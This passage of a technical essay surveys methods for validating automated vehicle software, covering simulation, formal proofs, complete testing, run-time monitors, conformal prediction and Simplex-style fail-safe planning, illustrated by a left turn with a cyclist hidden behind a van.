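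Developers could test whether their own software is rational. They would take scenes the vehicle already handles, widen the gap, rotate the map or add an irrelevant car, and publish how often a pass becomes a failure. A test can be informative even if that rate isn't zero. But if 4% of the easier cases failed after a harder one had passed, as for several of the eight autopilots, passing a hard case would be far too weak as evidence about easier ones to support a target of 10^−8 per hour. Until companies publish such results, outsiders have no good reason to assume that commercial autopilots are rational, and only weak evidence that they aren't.

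### What simulation can predict

Simulation is developers' best answer to the mileage problem. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, tests can run on thousands of computers at once, and engineers can repeat the whole test set for each new version. Waymo had reported 10 billion simulated miles by 2019, 36 times the zero-failure figure. Engineers can also fill those miles with difficult encounters, so a simulated mile may expose more defects than a mile on an empty motorway.

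*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) shows how much computing even a simple case takes. In its simulation, an automated car crosses a four-way junction while one other car approaches, and a noisy sensor reports the other car's position and speed. The simulation ran for three weeks on a computer cluster. When the other car came from the same arm as the automated car, 707.2 million runs produced 1,028 collisions, or 1.45 per million. When it came from the opposite arm, the rate was about 500 times higher.

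To find collisions faster, Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a type of neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples. The model generates sequences of sensor errors, and in each round it trains on those that brought the cars closest together. For the hardest case, training took 16 hours on a single graphics card. This makes simulation much better at finding failures, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the road. The researchers set the sensor noise high enough to produce enough collisions to study, so the failure rate of 1.45 per million applies to that noise level.

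Engineers use importance sampling to get a rate from deliberately difficult tests. If a hidden cyclist appears in the simulation a hundred times more often than on the road, each resulting collision counts as one hundredth of a collision. The correction is exact if the road frequency is right. If hidden cyclists are ten times as common as the engineers think, the estimate of collisions involving them is a tenth of what it should be, and further simulation makes the estimate more precise without correcting this error. According to the 2024 study of fleet data, some of the necessary recordings, such as those of emergency reactions and unexpected takeovers by the driver, can only come from customers' vehicles.

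The other road users in a simulation also have to be realistic. Simulated drivers fitted to one version of a planner may be inaccurate for the next version, given what Broaddus and colleagues found. Recordings played back unchanged are worse, because the recorded drivers never react to the new software.

A developer can check a simulator by using it to predict, before an update is released, how often vehicles will brake hard at a certain type of junction, then comparing the prediction with fleet data within weeks of the release. Agreement on common events would be evidence that the simulator is accurate, but weaker evidence for its predictions about deaths, which may depend on combinations of circumstances that neither the simulation nor the fleet has yet produced. Neither of the 2025 experiments makes this comparison, so neither provides evidence that a simulated failure rate matches the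 rate on the road. Wang and colleagues compare their generated collisions with other collisions from the same simulator, and Li and colleagues compare autopilots with theoretical limits. Both experiments can still reveal software defects, and a defect that engineers trace to a line of code is real however often it occurs.

Many simulations also bypass part of the model builder. In Wang and colleagues' simulated junction, the planner receives the other car's true position plus random error, so its model always includes that car. A planner can pass millions of such runs without ever having to make a decision using a model that leaves out a road user, such as the cyclist behind the van.

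## Proving properties of every model the vehicle might build

A proof could cover every model that a vehicle might ever build, including models of junctions nobody has thought of, whereas testing covers only the models the vehicle happened to build during the tests. The models are new each time, but the model builder is fixed at release. If engineers can prove once that every model it produces has a certain property, nobody needs to inspect each new model for that property. People trust pocket calculators for the same reason, even though the makers never tested most of the possible sums.

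### The parallel with compilers

A compiler translates human-readable programs into instructions a processor can run. Its developers cannot know in advance every program it will translate, just as a carmaker cannot know every junction a vehicle will meet. They can prove once that the compiler translates every program correctly, as the developers of CompCert, a C compiler, did with a computer-checked proof. Alternatively, they can run a checker after each translation to compare the output with the input, a method called translation validation. The equivalent in an automated vehicle is a component that checks each model or plan as the vehicle produces it.

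The parallel with compilers is limited. A compiler receives the whole program, and whether its translation is correct depends only on that program and the output. A model builder's output has to match the street, but the software has only camera images and laser returns, which never capture the street in full. Neither a proof nor an on-board checker can therefore compare the model with the street itself.

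The step from model to plan is much more like compilation, because engineers can define exactly what the model and the plan mean. Researchers have made more progress with proofs for this step. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022) cites a motion planner that other researchers had verified with Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs.

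### The claim and its premises

Let S be a class of situations, such as all junctions with yield signs in daylight. For a situation s, let m(s) be the run-time model that the vehicle builds and d(m(s), s) its error, meaning how far it departs from the real situation. A(s) means that the other road users in s keep to stated assumptions. The claim is then

for every s in S: if d(m(s), s) ≤ e and A(s), then plan(m(s)) is safe in s

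Engineers can prove this implication before release if the planner is simple enough to analyse. They usually do this by adding a margin. Suppose the model can be wrong by up to 1 metre in position and 0.5 metres per second in speed. The oncoming car in the left turn was 48.3 metres away and closing at 12 metres per second, so the planner treats it as 47.3 metres away and closing at 12.5. This leaves 3.8 seconds for the turn instead of 4.0, and a plan that is safe with 3.8 seconds is safe for any real car whose position and speed are within those errors.

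The implication does not establish that its conditions hold on any particular street. If engineers have proved it, the probability of an unsafe decision is at most

P(s is outside S) + P(error exceeds e) + P(A fails)

and they need separate evidence for each term.

To check the error, testers can drive past scenes that a more accurate instrument has also measured, and count how often the model is wrong by more than e. This is still a statistical test, but it can need much less driving than counting crashes. If one excessive error in a thousand led to a crash (an invented figure), a target of 10^−8 crashes per hour would allow 10^−5 excessive errors per hour. A hundred vehicles could demonstrate that rate by driving continuously for about 125 days without an excessive error, instead of the 340 years that counting crashes would take. A real figure for how often excessive errors lead to crashes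 would need its own evidence.

Deciding what the error should measure is harder. Li, Lee and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* that a model can make harmless errors in visual detail and also fail to predict the one transition that makes a catastrophe inevitable. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure. If the model omits a cyclist, the error would have to count as unlimited, unless the model contains a stand-in for anyone who might be there.

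Nobody can establish before release that other road users will keep to the assumptions, so engineers can only choose assumptions that people rarely break. The weaker these assumptions are, the more cautiously the vehicle has to drive. The standard IEEE 2846 gives a framework for setting minimum assumptions about reasonably foreseeable speeds, accelerations and manoeuvres. The review *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes among its open problems how to argue convincingly that the foreseeable scenarios are complete and how to build the machinery to check conformance.

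*Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) states that nobody can guarantee a correct outcome if one road user's behaviour falls outside what another assumes. The paper widens the assumptions to include people who sometimes break the law, but it still requires everyone to put safety first, which a driver looking at a phone does not do.

Engineers can define the class S before release, but they can only estimate how often traffic will leave it. On the road, the vehicle has to recognise when traffic has left S, using a model that may be wrong.

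### Contracts between vehicles

Bozga and Sifakis prove an implication of this kind with assume-guarantee contracts, in which a component guarantees something on condition that its surroundings meet a guarantee too. In their 2022 design, a central coordinator allots each vehicle a free stretch of road ahead. A vehicle that can stop within its stretch at the start of a cycle guarantees that it will stay inside it. If the stretches do not overlap and every vehicle has met its guarantee, the coordinator guarantees that the new stretches will not overlap either. So if no stretches overlap in the first cycle, none overlap in any later one. A property that each step preserves in this way is called an inductive invariant, and this one rules out collisions.

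Real roads have no coordinator. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, replace it with traffic rules that each vehicle applies for itself. Their autopilot treats every situation as open road, a merge or a crossing, and has policies for each. At a crossing with a yield sign, the vehicle approaches at a speed from which it can always stop at the sign, and it goes only if

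V × T + B(V) ≤ D

V is the speed limit on the priority road, T is the time the vehicle needs to get clear, B(V) is the distance a car needs to stop from speed V, and D is the distance from the nearest arriving car to the conflict point. The condition leaves the arriving car enough room to stop even after the vehicle has cleared the crossing. With a limit of 50 kilometres per hour, 4 seconds to clear, and braking at 3.4 metres per second squared (a value from their examples), D must be at least 84 metres.

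Because the formula uses the speed limit instead of the car's actual speed, the vehicle does not have to infer what the driver intends. If the vehicle cannot see far enough, the autopilot places a fictitious car at the edge of the view, travelling at the speed limit. This car is the stand-in that the error measure requires. If the rule were extended to cyclists riding at up to 7 metres per second, the vehicle would need a clear view of 35 metres of cycle lane, but a van parked just before the junction would leave only a few metres visible.

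The vehicle would therefore wait until the van drove off. The policy doesn't let it pass the sign before the way is clear, so it can't creep forward to look. It would also keep waiting if an oncoming driver stopped 20 metres away and waved it through. The proof guarantees only safety, so it doesn't rule out waiting indefinitely.

The main theorem is that traffic which starts safe stays safe, whatever the number of vehicles. It depends on four assumptions that Bozga and Sifakis call mild:

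- Stretches of road separate all merges and junctions.
- Speed limits do not rise on the approach to a junction.
- The computing cycle is short enough, about 0.2 seconds where the lowest limit is 5 kilometres per hour.
- The vehicle's view never shrinks from one cycle to the next, and it can see the whole junction from the entrance.

A lorry pulling up alongside can break the last one. The theorem also assumes that perception supplies a correct map of the surrounding traffic, so e is zero. Every vehicle must apply these same policies, which requires more than obeying the law. The only obstacles are vehicles and signals, so pedestrians are excluded. The theorem doesn't even cover the left turn from the first section, because the proof for traffic lights requires that conflicting routes never have green at the same time, and in that turn the oncoming car also has green. Engineers would have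 to treat the turn as a crossing with a yield sign and extend the proof.

So the theorem is far from a proof about real streets. It is useful in practice because it states the conditions on which safety depends, and engineers can turn several of them, such as the one about the view, into run-time monitors.

A year earlier, Sifakis and Harel (2023) argued in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that autonomous systems are too complex for traditional model-based techniques, so simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate a whole system. The theorem doesn't contradict them, because it covers decisions and takes perception as given. Bozga and Sifakis list implementation and validation in simulation as future work.

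### Tests that amount to a proof

Some software is simple enough for a finite set of tests to prove it correct. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) defines a test suite as complete if, under stated hypotheses, every correct implementation passes every test and every faulty one fails at least one.

The example is the controller of an autonomous freight train. It receives the train's position and speed, its permission to proceed, a confidence value for the position, and a signal that indicates obstacles. It can brake, coast or accelerate. Position and speed can take infinitely many values, but the controller reacts only to certain conditions, such as whether the train exceeds its maximum speed. Combining these conditions gives 28 classes of input. All inputs in a class have the same effect, so testing one input from each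 class is enough.

The controller has six internal states. Each test brings the controller into one of these states in at most two steps, applies an input from one of the 28 classes, and then applies another input to identify the resulting state. Covering all the states and classes this way takes about 600 tests of at most four steps each. Trying every sequence of four classes would take 28^4, or 614,656, tests.

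The proof assumes that the code has no extra states and that it uses the same conditions as the specification. If a programmer had added a special rule for speeds above 20 metres per second, checking only a representative speed of 15 could miss it. Engineers can check both assumptions before release with static analysis, which examines source code without running it.

A vehicle contains software of this kind, possibly including the rule that decides which hypotheses to drop from a crowded model. A complete test suite could show that this rule never drops a possible cyclist from a blocked lane. But the method cannot show that the builder put the cyclist in the model, just as the train's 600 tests take the obstacle signal as given. The train's environment is also easier, because it runs on rails and the signalling system keeps other trains away.

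Eder and colleagues use complete test suites only for software modules and run separate system tests on the assembled train. They exclude neural networks, and plans that a system creates or changes while running, from their paper. A trained network has no readable list of conditions from which to form the 28 classes, so the method cannot be applied to the part of the model builder that most needs it.

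### Induction over components

Chip designers validate devices with trillions of transistors without simulating a whole chip at the level of physics. *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes to borrow their method, which works like mathematical induction. Engineers verify each component exhaustively and then treat it as correct. Design rules separate the components so that they can affect one another only through the wiring, and software checks that the separation holds across the chip. Engineers then verify the assembled components with simpler mathematics, treat the assembly as a component, and repeat the process one level up. They need Maxwell's equations only inside the smallest parts, and can use circuit theory at the next level and logic above that.

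In a vehicle, the components would be perception, prediction and planning, and the error limit e would be part of the contract between them. Each team could then verify its own component. The review acknowledges that simulations of driving have no clear levels of abstraction and end-to-end networks do not fit this kind of division.

Another obstacle is that errors in perception carry over into planning. If perception misses a cyclist, the plan won't account for them. Bozga and Sifakis note that modular driving software tends to compound errors and lose information. Chips avoid this because a logic gate reads a slightly weak signal as a one and outputs a full-strength one, so small errors don't build up along the chain. Chip designers also accept slower and more expensive chips to keep parts separate, whereas nobody designed road users to be separate. Traffic lights and kerbs keep some road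 users apart, and motorways do so better, which is one reason to expect proofs to work on motorways first.

### How much of the world to include

For all these methods, someone must decide what the model should contain. Werner Damm and Bernd Finkbeiner addressed this choice in *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?* (2011). They look for a strategy that leaves no room for remorse, meaning that whatever the surroundings do, no other strategy would have done better against the same behaviour. A world model is large enough if it allows such a strategy, because observing more could not lead to a better one.

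Suppose the oncoming car has gone, the van still blocks the cycle lane, and a camera on the traffic light could send the vehicle a picture of the lane.

| Strategy | Nobody behind the van | Cyclist behind the van |
|---|---|---|
| Turn at once | Crosses without delay | Collision |
| Wait | Needless delay | Safe |
| Turn only if the camera shows an empty lane | Crosses without delay | Safe |

Without the camera, neither choice is always best, because turning is worse if there is a cyclist and waiting is worse if there isn't. With the camera, the last strategy is at least as good as the others in both columns. Adding the colour of the van would change nothing, so the model can leave it out. The vehicle needs the larger model because it also has to make progress. If safety were the only goal, it wouldn't need the camera either, because waiting is safe in both columns.

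This gives engineers a principled way to decide which omissions matter, but only among phenomena that somebody has already described formally. If they forgot about parked vans, for example, this method wouldn't reveal the omission.

### The driving test

One argument against demanding a proof from an automated vehicle is that it sets a double standard, because licensing authorities prove nothing about human drivers. An examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour, and the state then trusts that person to make sense of unfamiliar junctions for decades, though no one has validated the mental models the driver will form.

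Sifakis replies that the test works because examiners can assume that any human candidate has a mental picture of how the world works, understands the rules of the road, can tell what other drivers intend to do, and can judge right from wrong when something unexpected happens. A machine that passes has shown only that it can behave similarly under controlled conditions, and in his view it has none of these abilities.

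That last claim is too strong for the vehicles described here, which do build a model of the world and estimate intentions, however imperfectly. Richens, Everitt and Abel prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to generalise to multi-step, goal-directed tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment. But their theorem assumes that the agent generalises, and a short test can't show that a machine does. The model could also be accurate for ordinary traffic and wrong about a rare event.

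Sifakis's reply is more convincing as a point about evidence. Authorities have long records of how people drive after passing the test, and a learner who copes with one roundabout will usually cope with the next. That inference is much weaker for machines, since five of the eight autopilots in the previous section failed some easier cases after passing harder ones. A licence also covers only one driver, while a flaw in a model builder is present in every vehicle that runs it. An authority could eventually give machines a short test too, if records showed that those that pass go on to drive safely, but each major software update would make the records less relevant.

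## Checking the model against observations while driving

Before release, engineers have to allow for every junction a vehicle might meet, but on the road the vehicle deals with one at a time and can count the cars there and measure their speeds. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* that some checks become feasible once the system is running, because many variables left open during development then have definite values. The vehicle also receives new measurements several times a second and can compare them with its model's predictions.

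### Residual tests

The difference between a measured and a predicted value is called a residual. Suppose the model puts a car at 20.0 metres, the sensors measure 21.5 metres, and such residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres when the model is right. The squared normalised error is

((21.5 − 20.0) / 0.5)² = 9

If the errors follow a bell curve, a correct model gives a value below 3.84 in 95% of checks, so a value of 9 sets off an alarm.

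At that threshold, a correct model also sets off an alarm in one check out of twenty, or every two seconds for each car at ten checks a second. Chance produces a value of 9 or more in about one check out of 370, or every 37 seconds per car. Suppose that drivers start a new manoeuvre in one cycle out of a thousand, and that half of these changes cause an error this large. The probability of such an error per cycle is then 0.0005 from a new manoeuvre and 0.0027 from chance, so only about 16% of these alarms reflect a real change.

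A single alarm also doesn't identify its cause, and the right response depends on the cause. The vehicle should revise its estimate of the driver's intention if the driver braked, discard the measurement if the sensor picked up a different car, and widen all its margins if 0.5 metres is too small a standard deviation for wet weather.

Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the test then misses more errors. Limiting false alarms to one per car per hour requires a threshold of about 17.6, which lets through any error below 2.1 metres. Small persistent errors pass at either threshold. If a car is always half a metre further away than predicted, each check gives a value of 1, which is the average for a correct model. Engineers can detect such an error by adding up the signed, normalised errors. After 16 checks the sum is 16, while for a correct model with independent errors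 it has a standard deviation of only 4. This is slower than a single check, however, because 16 checks take 1.6 seconds.

### ModelPlex

A residual test can show that a prediction failed, but not whether the failure matters for safety. A safety proof establishes safety only for a mathematical model. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the proof implies that the real machine is safe only to the extent that the model is adequate. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) combines the two approaches by deriving the run-time check from the proof.

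Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the amount of water x and sets a flow f, which must satisfy −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, where m is the tank's capacity. The method has four steps:

1. Before the system runs, engineers use a theorem prover to show that a tank that starts with between 0 and m litres always stays in that range, whichever permitted flows the controller chooses.
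2. The theorem prover then derives an arithmetic condition on two successive states, which holds only if the model could have produced the second state from the first. For the tank, the flow must be one that the rule permits, the new amount must equal the old amount plus flow times elapsed time, neither amount may be negative, and no more than ε seconds may have passed.
3. While the system runs, a monitor inserts the measured values into this condition.
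4. If the condition fails, a fallback takes over.

Suppose the tank holds up to 10 litres, ε is 2 seconds and there are 9 litres in the tank. The controller may add at most 0.5 litres per second. If it chooses 0.4, the tank will contain 9.8 litres two seconds later, according to the model. If the sensor reads 9.95, the tank has not overflowed, but the proof no longer applies, because water is coming from somewhere the model leaves out. A monitor that checked only for overflow would not react until the tank had already overflowed.

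A proof might assume that the car ahead never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared. If that car's measured speed falls from 20.0 to 19.2 metres per second in a tenth of a second, it is braking at 8 metres per second squared, and the assumption has failed even if there is still plenty of room. But if each speed measurement can be wrong by 0.1 metres per second, the true deceleration could be anywhere from 6 to 10. Mitsch and Platzer therefore include sensor errors and disturbances in the model before they prove it safe. The monitor then accepts any reading that a permitted error could explain, so it raises fewer false alarms but misses some real violations.

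They derived monitors for models of adaptive cruise control, speed limits, train control and a mobile robot. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the method with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for keeping safe distances.

The guarantee is

start(s₀) and M(s₀, s₁) and … and M(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) ⟹ safe(sₙ)

where s₀ to sₙ are the observed states and M is the monitor's condition. If engineers have proved the model safe from every permitted starting state, the system started in one, and every pair of successive observations has passed, then the current state is safe. This does not cover the next state or the moments between observations. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that by the time this monitor detects a deviation, the system may already be unsafe. To prove that the fallback keeps the system safe, they need a known limit on how far reality can depart from the model, and another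 monitor that checks in advance whether a deviation within that limit could cause harm. Without such a limit, the fallback is only a best effort.

The guarantee also depends on what the sensors measure. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that sensors can observe only in part, and expresses the guarantee in terms of current measurements and control choices. If a cyclist appears in neither the model nor the measurements, the condition has no variable for that cyclist, so the cyclist cannot cause it to fail. ModelPlex can therefore detect some breaches of the assumptions about other road users, which engineers could only estimate before release, but only for road users the vehicle has detected.

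### Comparing two sensors

A vehicle can check whether its list of objects is complete by comparing lists from different sensors. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) do this with a camera and a lidar in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*. Each sensor has its own trained detector, which lists the class, size and distance of each object it detects.

The software first calculates a region of interest around the vehicle from its speed, steering angle and braking ability, and ignores objects outside it. It then looks for pairs of objects, one from each list, whose attributes differ by less than set thresholds. Because the sensors run at different rates, the published algorithm allows some time for a match to appear for each object, and reports an inconsistency if none does. It treats two empty lists as consistent.

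Aslam and colleagues tried this on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car, in three scenes without moving objects. The monitor reported an inconsistency when only the lidar detected a wooden pedestrian inside the region. It reported none when the pedestrian stood outside the region, or when both sensors detected a traffic light. All three results were as intended, but three scenes are too few to estimate an error rate. The researchers left the vehicle's response to an inconsistency for future work. It is difficult to design because a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. If each sensor reported a nonexistent object once in a thousand frames, a vehicle processing ten frames a second would get a false alarm about every 50 seconds.

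A second sensor helps less if it misses the same objects as the first. Suppose each detector misses one cyclist in a hundred. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same cyclist once in 10,000 encounters. If half of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as the cyclist's unusual posture, both miss the cyclist about once in 200 encounters, or 50 times as often. The experiment used two separate sensors, but both channels used the same type of detector and the distances came from the lidar camera's data, which made the channels less independent.

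### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A vehicle can also check whether its situation resembles the training data. For example, it can use a network trained to compress and reconstruct scenes. The network should reconstruct familiar scenes well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar one. This can give a warning before any prediction has failed. But the vehicle may predict an unfamiliar scene well, such as one with a strangely painted van, and may miss a hazard in a familiar one, such as a cyclist hidden behind an ordinary van. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that such methods depend on training data that fully represent real traffic. They instead monitor prediction errors and raise an alarm when the errors no longer follow their usual pattern.

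Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, found that prediction errors alternate between a low and a high mode even in familiar traffic. The probability of switching modes from one step to the next was 0.15 to 0.32 on motorways and 0.91 in areas full of pedestrians. A simple threshold would flag many of these ordinary switches as unfamiliar traffic.

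Their detector therefore examines pairs of successive errors in blocks of 50 steps. It measures how far the pairs in block k differ from those in the training data, a distance D, and adds up the excess over a fixed allowance ζ:

W(k) = max(0, W(k − 1) + D(k) − ζ)

It raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold. The maximum keeps W from falling so low during a long quiet period that a later alarm would be delayed.

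Guo and Su compared several detectors on recordings of motorways in the United States, mixed city traffic in Boston and Singapore, and dense city traffic in Beijing. One, from *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), sets separate thresholds for the two modes. The table's percentages are the share of familiar cases that set off an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. The delays are for errors that follow bell curves.

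| Detector | Motorway | Mixed city | Dense city | Delay in time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of each error by itself | 62% | 71% | 78% | 59.4 |
| Separate thresholds for two modes (2025) | 36% | 43% | 51% | 26.9 |
| Pairs of successive errors (2026) | 24% | 31% | 39% | 17.5 |

The newest detector is the best of the three, but it raises far too many false alarms for a vehicle to stop at every alarm. If 1% of motorway situations were unfamiliar, only about 4% of its alarms would be genuine.

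The delays are harder to interpret. At ten steps a second, 17.5 steps is 1.75 seconds, but at two steps a second it is nearly nine. The full error of a three-second prediction can't be measured until three seconds have passed. Guo and Su report these delays at a mean time to false alarm of "about 2" without giving the unit. It can't be time steps, since a false alarm would then usually come long before a real one. They also describe the blocks as non-overlapping, so the detector can raise an alarm only once every 50 steps. They don't explain how its worst-case average delay can then be as short as 17.5 steps.

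The paper proves limits on both the delay and the false alarms, but the false-alarm limit depends on an allowance, ζ, that makes W drift downwards in familiar traffic. Guo and Su set ζ equal to the average distance in familiar data, which would leave W with no drift.

The unfamiliar cases were also artificial. Guo and Su shifted recorded positions by half a metre on average and at most one metre, keeping speeds and accelerations within normal limits. This increased the average prediction error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. Snow or a street parade might be easier or harder to detect than these shifts. In the 2025 paper, the engineer chooses the smallest shift the detector should find, and the guarantee explicitly applies only to shifts at least that large.

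### Conformal prediction

The vehicle can surround each prediction with a region large enough to contain most errors, instead of waiting for an alarm. Conformal prediction calculates this region from past errors without assuming that they follow a bell curve or relying on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty.

Suppose engineers take 199 past encounters and record how far the car was from its predicted position after three seconds. They sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted miss rate α of 0.05, they choose the error with rank

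(n + 1)(1 − α) = 200 × 0.95 = 190

rounding up if necessary. If the 190th error is 2.1 metres, the region is a circle with a radius of 2.1 metres around each new prediction. It contains the car's true position with a probability of at least 95%, provided that the old and new encounters are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 200 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200, so it has a 190 in 200 chance of being among the lowest 190.

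This probability is an average over all encounters. If 90% of encounters are easy, and the region contains the car in 98% of those but only 68% of the difficult ones, the overall figure is still 95%. Successive frames of the same encounter don't count as separate encounters, because their errors are closely related.

The vehicle's own actions can break exchangeability. In the simulator study by Broaddus and colleagues, drivers behaved differently towards a car that always yielded than towards one that never did, so errors recorded with the first car would be of little use for predicting errors with the second. The regions can also break exchangeability, because smaller regions lead the planner to enter tight gaps more readily, and other drivers then brake and swerve in ways that are absent from the calibration data.

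Even if nobody reacts to the vehicle, its choice of when to turn affects how often the region is wrong during turns. Suppose the vehicle meets a thousand cars and the region misses 50 of them, which matches the expected rate of 5%. The vehicle turns only in the 200 cases where the region leaves its path free. All 50 misses could be among those 200, because a region in the wrong place can make the path look free. The miss rate when the vehicle turns would then be 25%.

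Adaptive versions change the region as results come in. In adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, the software updates the miss rate it uses for the next region:

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ × (α − miss(t))

Here miss(t) is 1 if the last region missed and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how quickly the region changes. A miss lowers α(t), which enlarges the next region, and a success shrinks it slightly. If α(t) falls to zero or below, the region becomes unlimited. The method does not assume exchangeability, so its guarantee holds even when other drivers react to the vehicle. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the share of misses over T predictions is within 96/T of 5%. Over 10,000 predictions, or about 17 minutes at ten a second, at most about 6% of the regions miss.

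But this guarantee covers a long-run average, not the next prediction, and misses can cluster. For example, after a minute on a quiet road without a miss, α(t) has risen from 0.05 to 0.35. The vehicle then reaches a busy junction with regions designed to miss about a third of the time. It would take 37 misses in a row, or 3.7 seconds, for the region to become unlimited. The correction comes even later in practice, because the software must wait three seconds to check a three-second prediction.

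### The cyclist behind the van

None of these checks would detect the hidden cyclist in the left turn. The vehicle has no track for the cyclist, so there is no residual. Both sensors see only a van, so their lists agree. Parked vans are common in training data, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would not flag this one. Conformal prediction puts regions only around the predicted positions of objects already in the model. ModelPlex would accept every observation, since the van stays where the model predicts. A check that rejects bad plans would also miss the cyclist if it used the same list of objects. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024), for example, checks planned trajectories against traffic law but assumes that the sensor data are accurate.

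The vehicle can still detect that information is missing. From its map and the position of the van, it can calculate how much of the cycle lane it can see. If a safe turn requires a clear view of 35 metres and the vehicle can see only five, a monitor can report the shortfall without any evidence of a cyclist. Engineers have to write this check in advance, so it works only for hiding places they thought of. The oncoming driver slowing down is another clue, but only if the model connects it with a possible cyclist.

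If both detectors miss a cyclist in plain view, the lidar may still receive reflections from a place where the model shows empty road. Software can flag that conflict without recognising what is there, but not if the cyclist reflects too little light back to the lidar.

### The driver who stops giving way

A wrong estimate of intention can also fit every measurement until it is too late to act on an alarm. Suppose the oncoming car is 24 metres from the conflict point, travelling at 8 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared. If it keeps braking at this rate, it will stop after 16 metres. The model's estimate is that the driver is giving way, so the automated vehicle starts its turn. The automated vehicle will enter the oncoming car's lane after 2 seconds and leave it after 4.

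The driver is in fact slowing for a pothole, and after 1.5 seconds, with 14.25 metres still to go, starts to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. Until then, the predicted motion is the same under both intentions. Every measurement is therefore equally likely under either one, and Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, however accurate the sensors are. Guo and Su's proofs exclude this case because they require errors to have distinguishable distributions before and after a change.

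Once the driver accelerates, the gap between the predicted and actual positions grows as 2t². With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the residual test raises an alarm when the gap reaches 0.98 metres, which takes 0.7 seconds. The alarm comes 2.2 seconds into the turn, when the vehicle is already in the other lane. The car reaches the conflict point at about 3.5 seconds, half a second before the vehicle would be clear.

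A more sensitive test would raise the alarm a few tenths of a second earlier at most, and would raise more false alarms. The vehicle could edge forward before committing to the turn and check whether the driver keeps braking, though this also influences what the driver does. Otherwise it has to allow for either of the driver's possible intentions before it starts the turn.

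## Checking a decision before the vehicle carries it out

In the turn with the pothole, no check of the model could raise an alarm in time. But the vehicle can check its plan before carrying it out and reject any turn that is unsafe under either of the driver's possible intentions. Engineers call this run-time assurance. A trusted component checks the main planner's decisions and takes over when a check fails.

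### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. An untrusted planner, possibly a neural network, proposes an action, and a trusted check tests whether the action is safe. If it isn't, a simpler fallback controller takes over. A switching rule determines when control passes to the fallback and when it returns to the planner. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare this to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls, where the learner can drive badly as long as the instructor can still step in.

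The vehicle must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. If the vehicle needs 25 metres to stop, a check that reacts to an obstacle at 20 metres is too late. A rule that always chose the fallback would be easy to prove safe, but the vehicle would make little progress.

To validate the planner, engineers would have to show that it makes good decisions with every model the vehicle might build. The check only has to answer a yes-or-no question about a finished plan, such as whether the vehicle could still stop in time. Engineers can write that question as a few formulas that don't change after release, and prove that any plan that satisfies them is safe under stated assumptions. The proof doesn't depend on the planner, so it still holds if the planner is bad or is later updated. The check does need a fallback that engineers can analyse and that always finishes its calculations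 on time. Pek and Althoff therefore don't use machine learning for the fallback in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*.

### Every lawful future

Online verification means proving a plan safe during the drive, for the traffic around the vehicle at that moment. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated an early version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. It relies on reachable sets. A car's reachable set contains every position and speed it could have at a given time under stated assumptions. On a straight road, a car with speed v that accelerates at no more than a and brakes at no more than b will travel between

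vt − ½bt² and vt + ½at²

metres in t seconds, until it stops or reaches the speed limit. The planner's prediction picks out the likely points in this range, while the check has to keep clear of all of it.

Pek and Althoff's method works in five steps:

1. For each detected road user, the software computes the region that this road user could occupy at each moment through any physically possible and lawful motion. It enlarges the region to allow for measurement errors.
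2. It takes the main planner's intended motion, which avoids only the most likely motion of others, and finds the latest point from which an escape is certain to exist.
3. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all the regions, by braking if that is enough and otherwise by swerving.
4. This trajectory must end in a state from which the vehicle can stay clear of collisions indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
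5. If all this succeeds, the vehicle may follow the intended motion up to that point, with the fail-safe trajectory attached. If not, it continues with the last combination that passed.

The safety proof is by induction. The vehicle starts at a standstill, which the method treats as safe. In each later cycle, it either receives a newly verified combination or keeps the old one, which already ends safely. It therefore always has a verified way to reach a safe state. In ordinary driving, a new combination arrives before the vehicle reaches the fail-safe part of the old one, so the vehicle rarely uses that part.

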